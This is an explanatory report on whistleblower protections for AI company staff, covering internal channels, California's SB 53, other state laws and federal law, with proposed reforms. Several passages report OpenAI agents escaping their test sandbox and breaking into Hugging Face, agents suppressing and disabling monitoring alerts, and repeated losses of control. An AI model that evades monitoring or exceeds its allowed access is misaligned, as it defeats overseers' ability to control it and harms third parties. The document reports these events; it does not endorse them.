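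OpenAI clearly permits staff to report to an outside authority, such as a regulator, Congress or California's Attorney General, without telling the company first. The list of permitted recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower, though AIWI found that it may be open to some outside research partners. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when AIWI wrote in December 2025. The officer knows the safety policy well but may also have approved the decision being reported. Anthropic lists two more channels in its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. It describes only the channel for violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy as anonymous. AIWI notes that unpublished policies cover other misconduct.

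OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories promise to maintain channels for concerns, let staff challenge decisions about risk and tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year. The policy must be readily available to workers, and the code lists publishing it on a website as one way to meet this requirement. Google and xAI can therefore keep their policies from the public without necessarily breaking the code.

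### How outsiders grade the policies

AIWI rates how much a company discloses, not how well its channel works. A company meets Level 0 if it discloses that it has a policy. Level 1 requires it to publish the policy, with details such as the channels, timelines, appeals and protections. Level 2 requires it to publish results, such as how many reports it received, how many reporters complained of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were. All six companies on AIWI's ratings page (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral) meet Level 0. Only OpenAI meets Level 1, and none meets Level 2.

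The rating for Anthropic is probably out of date. AIWI announced in December 2025 that Anthropic's transparency level had changed, but the ratings page still marks Anthropic "No" for Level 1 and describes OpenAI as the only company with a public policy.

These are modest requests by the standards of other industries. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. It also cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' systems in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three. That is a bad sign for staff at Google DeepMind, although the evaluation was not specific to AI.

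AIWI has assessed the quality of only one of these policies in detail. It compared OpenAI's 2024 policy with the EU's whistleblowing directive and the principles of the anti-corruption group Transparency International. Legal scholars and practitioners reviewed the analysis, and AIWI sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. In January 2026, AIWI judged that OpenAI's revised policy at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations, so they may not have caused the changes.

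AIWI still found no appeal process, no clear independence from Legal, HR and executives, and no binding language that would make the promises enforceable beyond what statutes already provide. It also noted that the policy does not commit OpenAI to SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly reports to the leadership. OpenAI may provide these anyway, but an employee who reads the policy would not know to expect them. The assessment is preliminary and based on the policy's text, so it can't show how OpenAI treats people who use the channel.

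The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more companies but is less informative about whistleblowing. The institute gathers survey answers and public documents, and assesses separately whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy and how good that policy is. For late 2025, it recorded that the Chinese developer Z.ai had skipped the whistleblowing questions, and that Alibaba's code of ethics sends reports to a compliance officer and promises no retaliation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Safety*, a secondary account, reports that Anthropic scored highest across all domains, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind also in the leading group. The other companies, among them Meta and xAI, lagged in several areas, including whistleblowing policies. Because these rankings reflect safety practices as a whole, Google DeepMind's place near the top is weak evidence about its internal reporting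 channel, whose rules it has not published.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* draws on messages its reporters saw and interviews with the employees. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

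OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the newspaper that the company took all security reports and concerns seriously and had internal channels for safety issues. He acknowledged that its security practices needed to evolve faster. These general answers don't explain why the executives rejected the two warnings. When a member of Congress wrote to OpenAI about the breach, the company did not mention the warnings in its reply of 31 August either, according to a later letter from House Democrats described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

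OpenAI's own report on the breach supports the employees' general point. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed models reaching the open internet by 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. The company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026) found in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In October, OpenAI said that its new monitoring system flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. Detection is easier in a replay, because engineers know what to look for, but the result suggests that better monitoring of the kind the two employees wanted could have given OpenAI time to intervene.

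It is not publicly known whether either employee used OpenAI's anonymous line, so the case is better evidence about its executives than about its formal channel. OpenAI's policy does list weaknesses in monitoring as an example of an AI safety concern, and it instructs managers to escalate concerns promptly. Compliance could have taken the warnings to the board's safety committee, or it could have closed the matter after finding that the executives were the right people to decide and had the relevant facts. If the employees had used the anonymous process under SB 53, the directors should have seen the warnings within about three months, although the act would not have required them to stop the tests.

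### Whether to report internally first

The best reason to start inside is speed. A developer can stop a test the same afternoon, whereas a regulator may need weeks to understand it. An internal report also makes it harder for the company to claim later that it didn't know. Internal reporting also seems to benefit companies. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of almost two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. The reports may have helped companies fix problems early, or it may only be that well-run companies encourage more of them.

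The main objection to reporting internally first is that the employer learns whom to punish. According to AIWI, 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all whistleblowers report internally first. Among people who received SEC awards in 2021, the share was about 75%. If that were true of all whistleblowers, those who started internally would suffer retaliation about six times as often as those who went straight outside. If the share were 90%, they would suffer it about twice as often, and at 95% there would be no difference. Award winners are unlikely to be typical, so the true ratio is unknown. But an employer can't retaliate over a report it doesn't know about, and going to a regulator in confidence may keep the employer from finding out for longer.

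An internal report may also give managers time to delete records or prepare a defence. Because of this and the risk of retaliation, the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, generally advises against using internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers. Its founder's law firm represents whistleblowers, so it probably sees more cases that went badly than cases that a manager resolved.

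If a tester finds a fault that no executive has heard about, and fixing it would not delay a release by much, she has good reason to expect that telling the company will work. If executives already know about the danger and have accepted it to meet a deadline, as the two OpenAI employees were reportedly told, a second internal report is useful mainly if it reaches the board. AIWI and METR's guide both suggest consulting a lawyer before making a serious report, even an internal one. A lawyer can check that the statute names the recipient and help her record what she reported and when.

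Neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's policy requires staff to use the internal channel before reporting outside the company. An employee who faces an imminent release can report to the company and to an authority on the same day, without waiting for the company's answer.

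## Reporting to a state authority in the United States

Two laws can protect an employee in California who takes a concern to a state authority. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers employees in every industry, but only when they report suspected lawbreaking. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53's whistleblower chapter (sections 1107 and 1107.1 of the same code) has also protected some AI staff who report a grave danger, even if no law has been broken.

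### Reports of lawbreaking under section 1102.5

Section 1102.5 forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee who tells a government or law enforcement agency about a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local regulation. It also covers testimony to a public body holding an investigation or hearing. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation, so she is protected even if the company turns out to have acted lawfully.

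California's Supreme Court has read the section broadly, holding in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that a report is protected even if the recipient already knows about the violation. The case concerned a nightclub worker who complained of unpaid wages. Under the same rule, if several people at an AI company notice the same incident, the second to report it has the same protection as the first.

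The section doesn't help an employee whose company is doing something dangerous but legal. If the company releases a risky model with thin safeguards but tells the truth about them and breaks no law, the employee has no violation to report to the Attorney General. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a warning from the governor's expert advisory group that releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy may break no existing law.

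### What SB 53 counts as a danger

SB 53 protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The harm must pass the threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident. Under the definition that FindLaw prints, the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
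- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks that are otherwise large enough if they come from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from the model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

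The act doesn't define "specific and substantial". An employee who tells the Attorney General that AI is advancing too fast for anyone to control would probably not meet this standard, even if she is right. She would have a much stronger case if she named a model, the test it failed and the date of its planned release. It is also unclear how probable the harm must be. The risk must be "foreseeable and material". A 1% chance of a pandemic is arguably material, but no court is known to have decided the point.

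The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 covers foundation models, a broad class of general-purpose systems with no minimum size. Staff of a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from one of its smaller models, even though the act's transparency rules mostly concern frontier models, which are those above a computing threshold.

The employer must also be a frontier developer, and outsiders can't always tell which companies are. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. That count is probably out of date, because companies have trained more powerful models since then. But an employee may need internal records to show that her company qualifies.

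### Who is a covered employee, and what everyone else can report

Only covered employees, those responsible for dealing with the risk of a *critical safety incident*, can rely on the danger test. The whistleblower chapter defines such an incident as any of these:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death, injury or loss of property;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
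- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to produce it.

LawAI describes two ways to read "responsible". A broad reading covers everyone who works on information security, because they all help to prevent the theft of weights. A narrow reading covers only the safety team, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI expects that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are covered, but thinks a court may have to decide. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes an instruction to construe the act liberally, which favours the broad reading.

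Covered employees therefore have protection for reporting both catastrophic risks and violations of law. Section 1102.5 protects all other employees, but only for reporting violations.

The lower tier is more useful than it was before 2026, because SB 53 created new duties that developers can violate. A frontier developer now breaks the law by making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model.

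A large frontier developer must also comply with its own published safety framework, which makes it illegal to break some of its promises, but the company chooses what to promise. If a framework commits managers only to "consider" outside testing, an employee will struggle to show that skipping the testing was a violation. The company can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Staff who think the new version is reckless would have no violation to report, and only covered employees could rely on the danger test instead.

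### Whom the employee can tell, and what her contract can forbid

SB 53 lists three kinds of recipient for reports of catastrophic risk: the Attorney General, any "federal authority", and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. The act doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress.

The Office of Emergency Services is not on the list, although developers report their incidents there. An employee who suspects a violation of law can still report it to the office, because section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency. But if she warns the office about a danger that breaks no law, she may lose her protection, so she would be safer writing to the Attorney General.

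Covered employees may also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that officials must keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential during their initial review, so LawAI is too harsh on the hotline when it criticises California's official channels for not requiring anonymity or confidentiality. Confidentiality is less certain after that review. The Attorney General may pass a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. Journalists can't get the report through a public records request, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's records law.

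The act forbids a developer to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a silencing contract. Because the ban covers enforcement, a company can't use a confidentiality agreement signed before 2026 to stop a new report. Another clause, in the text printed by FindLaw, forbids new contracts that would prevent covered employees from making reports under section 1102.5.

Former employees have less certain protection because the ban refers to a "covered employee" and doesn't mention people who have left. A researcher who resigns and then writes to the Attorney General could argue that she was a covered employee when she signed the contract and that the act calls for a liberal reading. The act also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body, which could affect staff on defence projects.

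### Four people who write to the Attorney General

The people in this table are invented. The developer is a large frontier developer based in San Francisco.

| Person | What she reports | SB 53's whistleblower chapter | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-risk tester in San Francisco | A model due for release gives expert help with a pathogen, and its safeguards fail | Protects her | Protects her only if she also suspects a violation of law |
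| Policy manager in San Francisco | Managers skipped a test that the published safety framework requires | Protects her if her job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Protects her |
| Independent contractor at an evaluation firm | The developer lied in public about a failed test | Does not protect her | Does not protect her unless a court decides that she is really an employee |
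| Researcher employed in London | The same danger as the tester | Probably does not protect her | Probably does not protect her |

The tester has the clearest case. The company might answer that the model only repeats what anyone can look up. To use that exception, it would have to point to a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. A rival's chatbot giving the same answers would not be enough. The tester's report would therefore be stronger if it explained what the model adds to the published literature, for instance that it corrects mistakes a beginner would make.

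The policy manager needs the sentence in the framework that requires the test and some reason to believe that managers skipped it. She doesn't need to show that anyone is in danger. If the company has publicly claimed that it followed the framework, she can also report a misleading statement. Her task would be harder at a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million. The duty to comply with a framework applies only to large developers, so she would have to show that the company had made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

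The contractor may know more about the failed test than either of them, but both laws protect only employees. California presumes that many workers are employees unless the company that hires them can show otherwise, and LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are an employee. If the evaluation firm employed the contractor, section 1102.5 would bar it from punishing her for the report, but the developer could still give its next contract to another firm. A small firm that depends on one or two developers may find that threat hard to ignore.

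The London researcher's job, the subject of her report and its recipient all qualify, but she may not be covered because LawAI reads the Labor Code as governing only employment contracts under California law. She would have a better argument if the company had posted her to London for a few months on a Californian contract. Otherwise she would have to rely on British law.

### Whether the definitions are too narrow

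Under SB 53, employees at every level can report violations that did not exist before 2026. KALW's *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* (2026) reports that internet freedom advocates consider the law too watered down to protect whistleblowers effectively. That criticism goes too far given what employees can now report, but legislators did narrow the bill in its last weeks. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments removed protections for contractors, including outside auditors and people hired to attack models before release. They also limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm.

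LawAI criticizes the definitions in more detail. The harm threshold has no precedent in the danger-based whistleblower laws of other states, and an employee can rarely calculate how many people a new kind of model might hurt. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition excludes a model that contributes to hundreds of deaths one at a time. It also treats similar harms differently. The risk counts if a model acting alone shuts down a hospital network and 200 patients die, but not if criminals direct the same model to do it, because the cyberattack then had human oversight.

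The threshold is a little lower than LawAI's reference to fifty deaths suggests, because serious injuries also count. An employee also needs only reasonable cause to believe that the risk exists. Even so, nobody can tell her for certain whether her case qualifies before she reports, so a cautious employee may keep quiet.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted the law to be narrower still and objected to having a danger test at all. In a letter reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they argued that whistleblower laws should protect reports of illegal acts, so that employers and staff both know which reports are covered. They also called the test's wording subjective, a common objection to such tests, and opposed a special rule for one industry.

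Their claim that existing law already covered AI safety was weak. They cited a Californian statute on unsafe working conditions, but it protects workers who report dangers at work, not dangers to the public. They also wrote that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law of 2002, protects reports of dangers to public health, but its protection for employees of listed companies covers reports of fraud and breaches of securities rules.

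Some limits have better arguments behind them. LawAI accepts that reports of danger should be better informed if only safety staff can make them. A high threshold also keeps the Attorney General's attention on the gravest cases. A broader bill might not have become law, since Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED (*How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*) that he had worked hard to produce a bill that was meaningful and that Newsom would sign.

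These arguments support limiting who can report dangers more than they support the threshold of 50 people. A safety tester is as well informed about a risk to 20 people as about a risk to 60. The threshold is also unclear, because applying it requires a forecast that experts would dispute.

The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 is a hard case for these definitions. KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the breach, because nobody died or was injured and the harm was not catastrophic. KQED also says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test measured hacking ability. An employee could therefore argue that the breach was reportable if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get past its monitoring, but would also have to show that this deception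 materially increased a catastrophic risk.

A covered employee could have warned the Attorney General in June without waiting for harm to occur. The list of catastrophic risks includes both autonomous cyberattacks and escape from control. She would have had to show reasonable cause to believe that the agents could do more than $1 billion in damage, or seriously hurt more than 50 people, in one incident. That is arguable for agents that can break into other companies' systems, but in June she would not have had the breach as evidence.

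### New York and Illinois

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law applies in every industry. Since January 2022, it has protected employees, former employees and many individual contractors who report an activity that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that a significant harm to one person can qualify as such a danger. Workers can report to a wide range of public bodies, including regulators, law enforcement agencies and legislators. They must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer first, though there are exceptions, such as when the public faces an imminent and serious danger.

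The contractor and the policy manager in the table would therefore have more freedom to report in New York than in San Francisco. New York employers have been subject to a broader test for years, which also weakens the complaint that California was experimenting with an unusual one.

The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* explains that the act will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents, and will let the state's Attorney General sue those that don't. The version the legislature passed in 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Once these duties apply, an employee who reports that her company broke one will be reporting a violation of law under section 740.

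It is less clear whether the RAISE Act adds its own ban on retaliation. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* described such a ban in the proposed bill, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September 2025 that the bill protected employees and contractors. New York later amended the act, so a worker should check the final text before relying on those provisions. Until then, she should treat section 740 as her protection.

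In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James invited workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure portal, though no statute required her to. She can use these complaints before the RAISE Act takes effect because her office can already enforce other laws. According to Mondaq, these include a state data security law and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids hacking.

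Illinois has had a similar general rule since 1 January 2025, when amendments to its Whistleblower Act took effect. The act protects an employee who tells a government or law enforcement agency about something she believes in good faith to be illegal, or to pose a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety. It isn't limited to AI companies or to safety staff. An employee can report a danger without relying on Senate Bill 315, the state's measure on frontier AI, though any duties it places on developers would add to the violations she could report.

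These laws mainly help people who work in New York or Illinois. A tester in San Francisco can't get New York's broader protection by sending her report to James's portal.

### What California's Attorney General has done

Nobody outside the government can yet tell how many AI employees have used SB 53. Beginning on 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised totals for the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed. He does not seem to have published any earlier figures. The totals will be incomplete, because the act doesn't require them to include reports by other employees under section 1102.5, or reports made only to a manager or a federal authority.

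In April 2025, before SB 53 became law, ten former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company from moving control of its technology from a charity to a for-profit business. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker* names Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser, as one of them. OpenAI later restructured under an agreement with California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, so the former employees did not get the outcome they wanted. Their influence on the agreement is hard to judge, because labour leaders and nonprofits sent a similar petition the same month and Bonta's office had been questioning OpenAI since late 2024. They were not risking their jobs at OpenAI, because they had already left.

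On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. No court has ruled on either claim.

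Neither claim is for retaliation, so the case is unlikely to decide whether OpenAI treated any employee unlawfully. The complaint's caption doesn't cite SB 53, but Bonta could still invoke it because the Unfair Competition Law lets him rely on violations of other statutes.

The California Attorney General's complaint does quote current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the near term. But this is their opinion of where the technology is heading, and it includes no facts about a particular incident. The central figure, more than 80 losses of control, came from OpenAI itself. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two more pieces of evidence, both published by the company. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the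 company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

The state appears to have built much of its case from what OpenAI disclosed, without openly relying on a whistleblower. An employee may still have come forward. Investigators could have used a confidential report to decide what to ask for in their October subpoena, and a careful office would leave that report out of the complaint to protect the person who sent it.

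The suit may still change what AI staff can safely report. LawAI had worried that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger when nobody has broken a specific law. Bonta treats the danger itself as unlawful. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. Maintaining a public nuisance is a misdemeanour in California. If the courts accept that reckless testing can be a public nuisance, an engineer who reports such testing could argue that she is reporting a violation of law under section 1102.5. She would not have to be a covered employee or show that more than 50 people were at risk. Until a court rules, she can cite the Attorney General's complaint as a reason for believing the testing was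 unlawful, though a judge might not find that enough.

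## Reporting to federal agencies and Congress

Federal law protects staff at private companies only when they report on certain subjects, chiefly fraud on investors and misconduct under government contracts. It gives them no general protection for reporting a danger. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, the source of the "substantial and specific danger" test, does not cover private-sector staff. An AI safety researcher who wants to warn a federal agency therefore has to work out which other law covers her concern.

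### Fraud on investors

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars publicly traded companies from retaliating against employees who report certain frauds or violations of SEC rules. The frauds include securities fraud and wire fraud, which is a scheme to get money or property through lies sent electronically. An employee needs only a reasonable belief that a violation occurred, and may report it to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a manager.

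Protection under section 806 depends heavily on who employs the person reporting. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a joint analysis by AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, reports that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the section were dismissed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the section to such subsidiaries in 2010, which helps American staff of Google DeepMind, a subsidiary of the listed company Alphabet. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the section also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. An evaluator whose private firm tests models for Google may therefore be protected, but only when reporting fraud.

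Section 806 generally doesn't protect staff at a private developer. It applies only once a company has registered its shares for trading or has to send the SEC regular reports. Anthropic was about to meet that condition in late 2026. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 26 October the company publicly filed papers for a planned stock market listing, though filing alone doesn't bring a company under the section.

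The Dodd-Frank Act does cover private companies, which can also defraud their investors, but it protects employees only once they have reported to the SEC in writing. Suppose a researcher at a private developer believes the company lied about a safety test during a funding round. To have this protection when she confronts her manager, she would need to write to the SEC first. A researcher at a listed company could do either first and rely on section 806.

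### Government contracts

Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code bars federal contractors, their subcontractors and federal grant recipients from punishing employees who report wrongdoing. It covers reports of gross mismanagement of a contract, waste of federal money, a breach of law related to the contract, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Employees can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), the officials who manage the contract, law enforcement, or someone at their company who is responsible for dealing with misconduct. A similar statute covers defence contractors.

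This provision is the closest that current federal law comes to a danger test for AI staff. Several leading developers sell to the government, and their employees could argue that the provision protects a report about any dangerous model, because it does not expressly tie the danger to the contract. The company would reply that Congress did not intend a law about contractors to cover a model the government never bought. The employee's argument is much stronger if a federal agency uses the model in question.

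The False Claims Act, which punishes people who cheat the government, also bans retaliation against employees, contractors and agents who try to stop the cheating. Legal 500 notes that a whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and may receive a share of the money recovered. Legal 500 also suggests that "AI washing", or exaggerating what a company's AI does, could support such a suit.

### Recasting a safety concern as fraud

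Suppose a tester finds that her company's agents can leave their test environment, and that two already have. What she can safely report to a federal agency depends more on what the company has said about the danger than on the danger itself.

If an agent has already escaped and a listed company's annual report warns only that agents "could" escape, an employee can report that the company presented a past event as a possibility. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a similar lawsuit by investors to proceed. Google had found a flaw that exposed users' private data, but its parent company, Alphabet, continued to tell investors that its risks had not materially changed.

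If the company sells the model to a federal agency, the contract may require the company to disclose such escapes. A company that told the agency there were none, and took payment on that basis, may have made a false claim.

If a company has told the truth and made no promises to the government, an employee has no fraud to report. For protection, she would have to rely on a state law such as SB 53, or on section 4712 if the company is a federal contractor.

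Candid warnings to investors make it harder to recast a safety concern as a claim that investors were misled. Lau and colleagues quote a warning in Anthropic's listing papers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An employee who reports only that Anthropic is building something catastrophically dangerous can hardly claim that the company hid this from investors. She needs a specific fact that contradicts something the company told them. That fact must also be material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, and an escape that alarms safety researchers may not visibly affect the company's value.

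Even a successful fraud report may not remove the danger. The SEC can punish a misleading statement, but it has no general power to stop a company from running an unsafe test, so the company could correct its annual report and continue the test.

### Telling a member of Congress

Members of Congress can question executives in public, demand documents through their committees and press regulators to act. Section 806 and section 4712 both protect reports to members of Congress, so an employee whose concern falls under either law has the same protection whether she tells a senator or an agency. Dodd-Frank does not protect a report made only to Congress.

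An employee whose concern falls outside these statutes has little federal protection for going to Congress, though state law adds some. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers testimony at hearings, so an engineer who testifies to a Senate committee about suspected lawbreaking is much better protected than one who tells a senator's aide about a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 may not protect the second engineer, because it is unclear whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority".

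A subpoena, a formal order to testify or produce documents, would give an employee a strong defense against a claim that she broke her confidentiality agreement. It would not by itself stop an at-will employer from dismissing her.

Retaliation can also be a crime. Gitau and colleagues describe a Sarbanes-Oxley provision that sets a prison sentence of up to ten years for retaliating against someone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. They note that the provision does not cover reports to Congress. Enforcement also depends on a prosecutor's willingness to bring charges.

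### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover

Under the US Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, most AI staff would not have to search for a suitable statute. The bill covers two broad subjects.

An *AI security vulnerability* is a failure or lapse in security that "could potentially allow" a person to acquire emerging AI technology, by theft or other means. Technology is "emerging" if it is at least roughly as capable as the state of the art at the time. An engineer who finds that an intruder could copy the weights of her company's newest model could report the weakness before anyone tried. The definition fits less well if a model escapes on its own, because it could do so without any person acquiring it.

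An *AI violation* is either of two things:

- a violation of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The second would cover many legal but dangerous acts, including a reckless test of hacking agents, and it has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. But it refers to an appropriate response, and when someone first tells her manager about a danger, the company has not yet had a chance to respond. The company could therefore argue that there was no failure for her to report. She may be safer if her report also explains what the company should already have done.

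The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays them for work. This definition is not limited to AI companies, although Legal 500 describes the bill as protection for their staff. The bill could also protect a hospital nurse who reports that managers ignored evidence that a diagnostic system was missing strokes.

A worker may report to the Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement agencies, any member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, and anyone else working for the employer who she reasonably believes has authority to deal with the problem. Outside evaluators and journalists are not permitted recipients. The text does not restrict "law enforcement agency" to federal agencies, so a state attorney general's office probably qualifies.

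The worker must reasonably believe that the conduct is a vulnerability or a violation, and she must report it lawfully. Courts that apply the same phrase in Sarbanes-Oxley usually require that she sincerely hold the belief and that someone with her training could reasonably share it. A biosecurity specialist who misjudges an ambiguous test result would therefore keep her protection, but she would probably lose it if she ignored an obvious error in the test.

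A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary did not make a final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal district court and ask for a jury. The remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay.

No contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive these rights, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not have removed them. An agreement to go to arbitration first would not bind her either. However, the bill does not forbid a company to write a misleading clause, whereas SEC Rule 21F-17 does forbid this for reports to the SEC. The omission is odd, because Senator Grassley's office gave the "chilling effect" of sweeping confidentiality agreements as a reason for the bill in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Sayidali and colleagues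 cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that such agreements deter people even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced.

### Proposed amendments, and objections to the bill

AIWI supports the bill but wants Congress to strengthen it. Its July 2026 analysis, written with the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, sorts the proposed amendments into five groups. The table lists one gap from each group.

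| Group | Gap in the bill | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | A company can defend itself by pointing to any response it made to the danger, however cosmetic | Protect reports of the danger, whatever the response |
| People | A developer can punish a researcher from an evaluation organisation that works with it but is not paid by it | Cover anyone with written permission to use a non-public system |
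| Penalties | A company that retaliates owes money to the worker but pays no fine | Fine it up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, and make deliberate retaliation a crime |
| Remedies | A foreign researcher who loses her job may also lose her right to stay in the country | Let her stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending |
| Reporting channels | A worker who goes to the press after a regulator ignores her has no protection | Protect her if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious |

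The first change would fix a real weakness and have few drawbacks. For example, in the months before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could have argued that its existing monitoring was an appropriate response to the two employees' warnings. To show that the law protected them, the employees would then have had to argue that the monitoring was inadequate.

Timing is part of the problem for workers on visas. The bill already forbids employers to discriminate "in any other manner", which probably includes withdrawing a visa petition in retaliation. But a favourable judgment two years later would be little help to someone who had to leave the country within months.

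Fines based on revenue would be harder to get through Congress. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe $500 million for one violation. Protection for public disclosure would also meet resistance. Gitau and colleagues concede too much when they call it unprecedented in the United States, because federal employees already have some protection when they talk to the press. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights.

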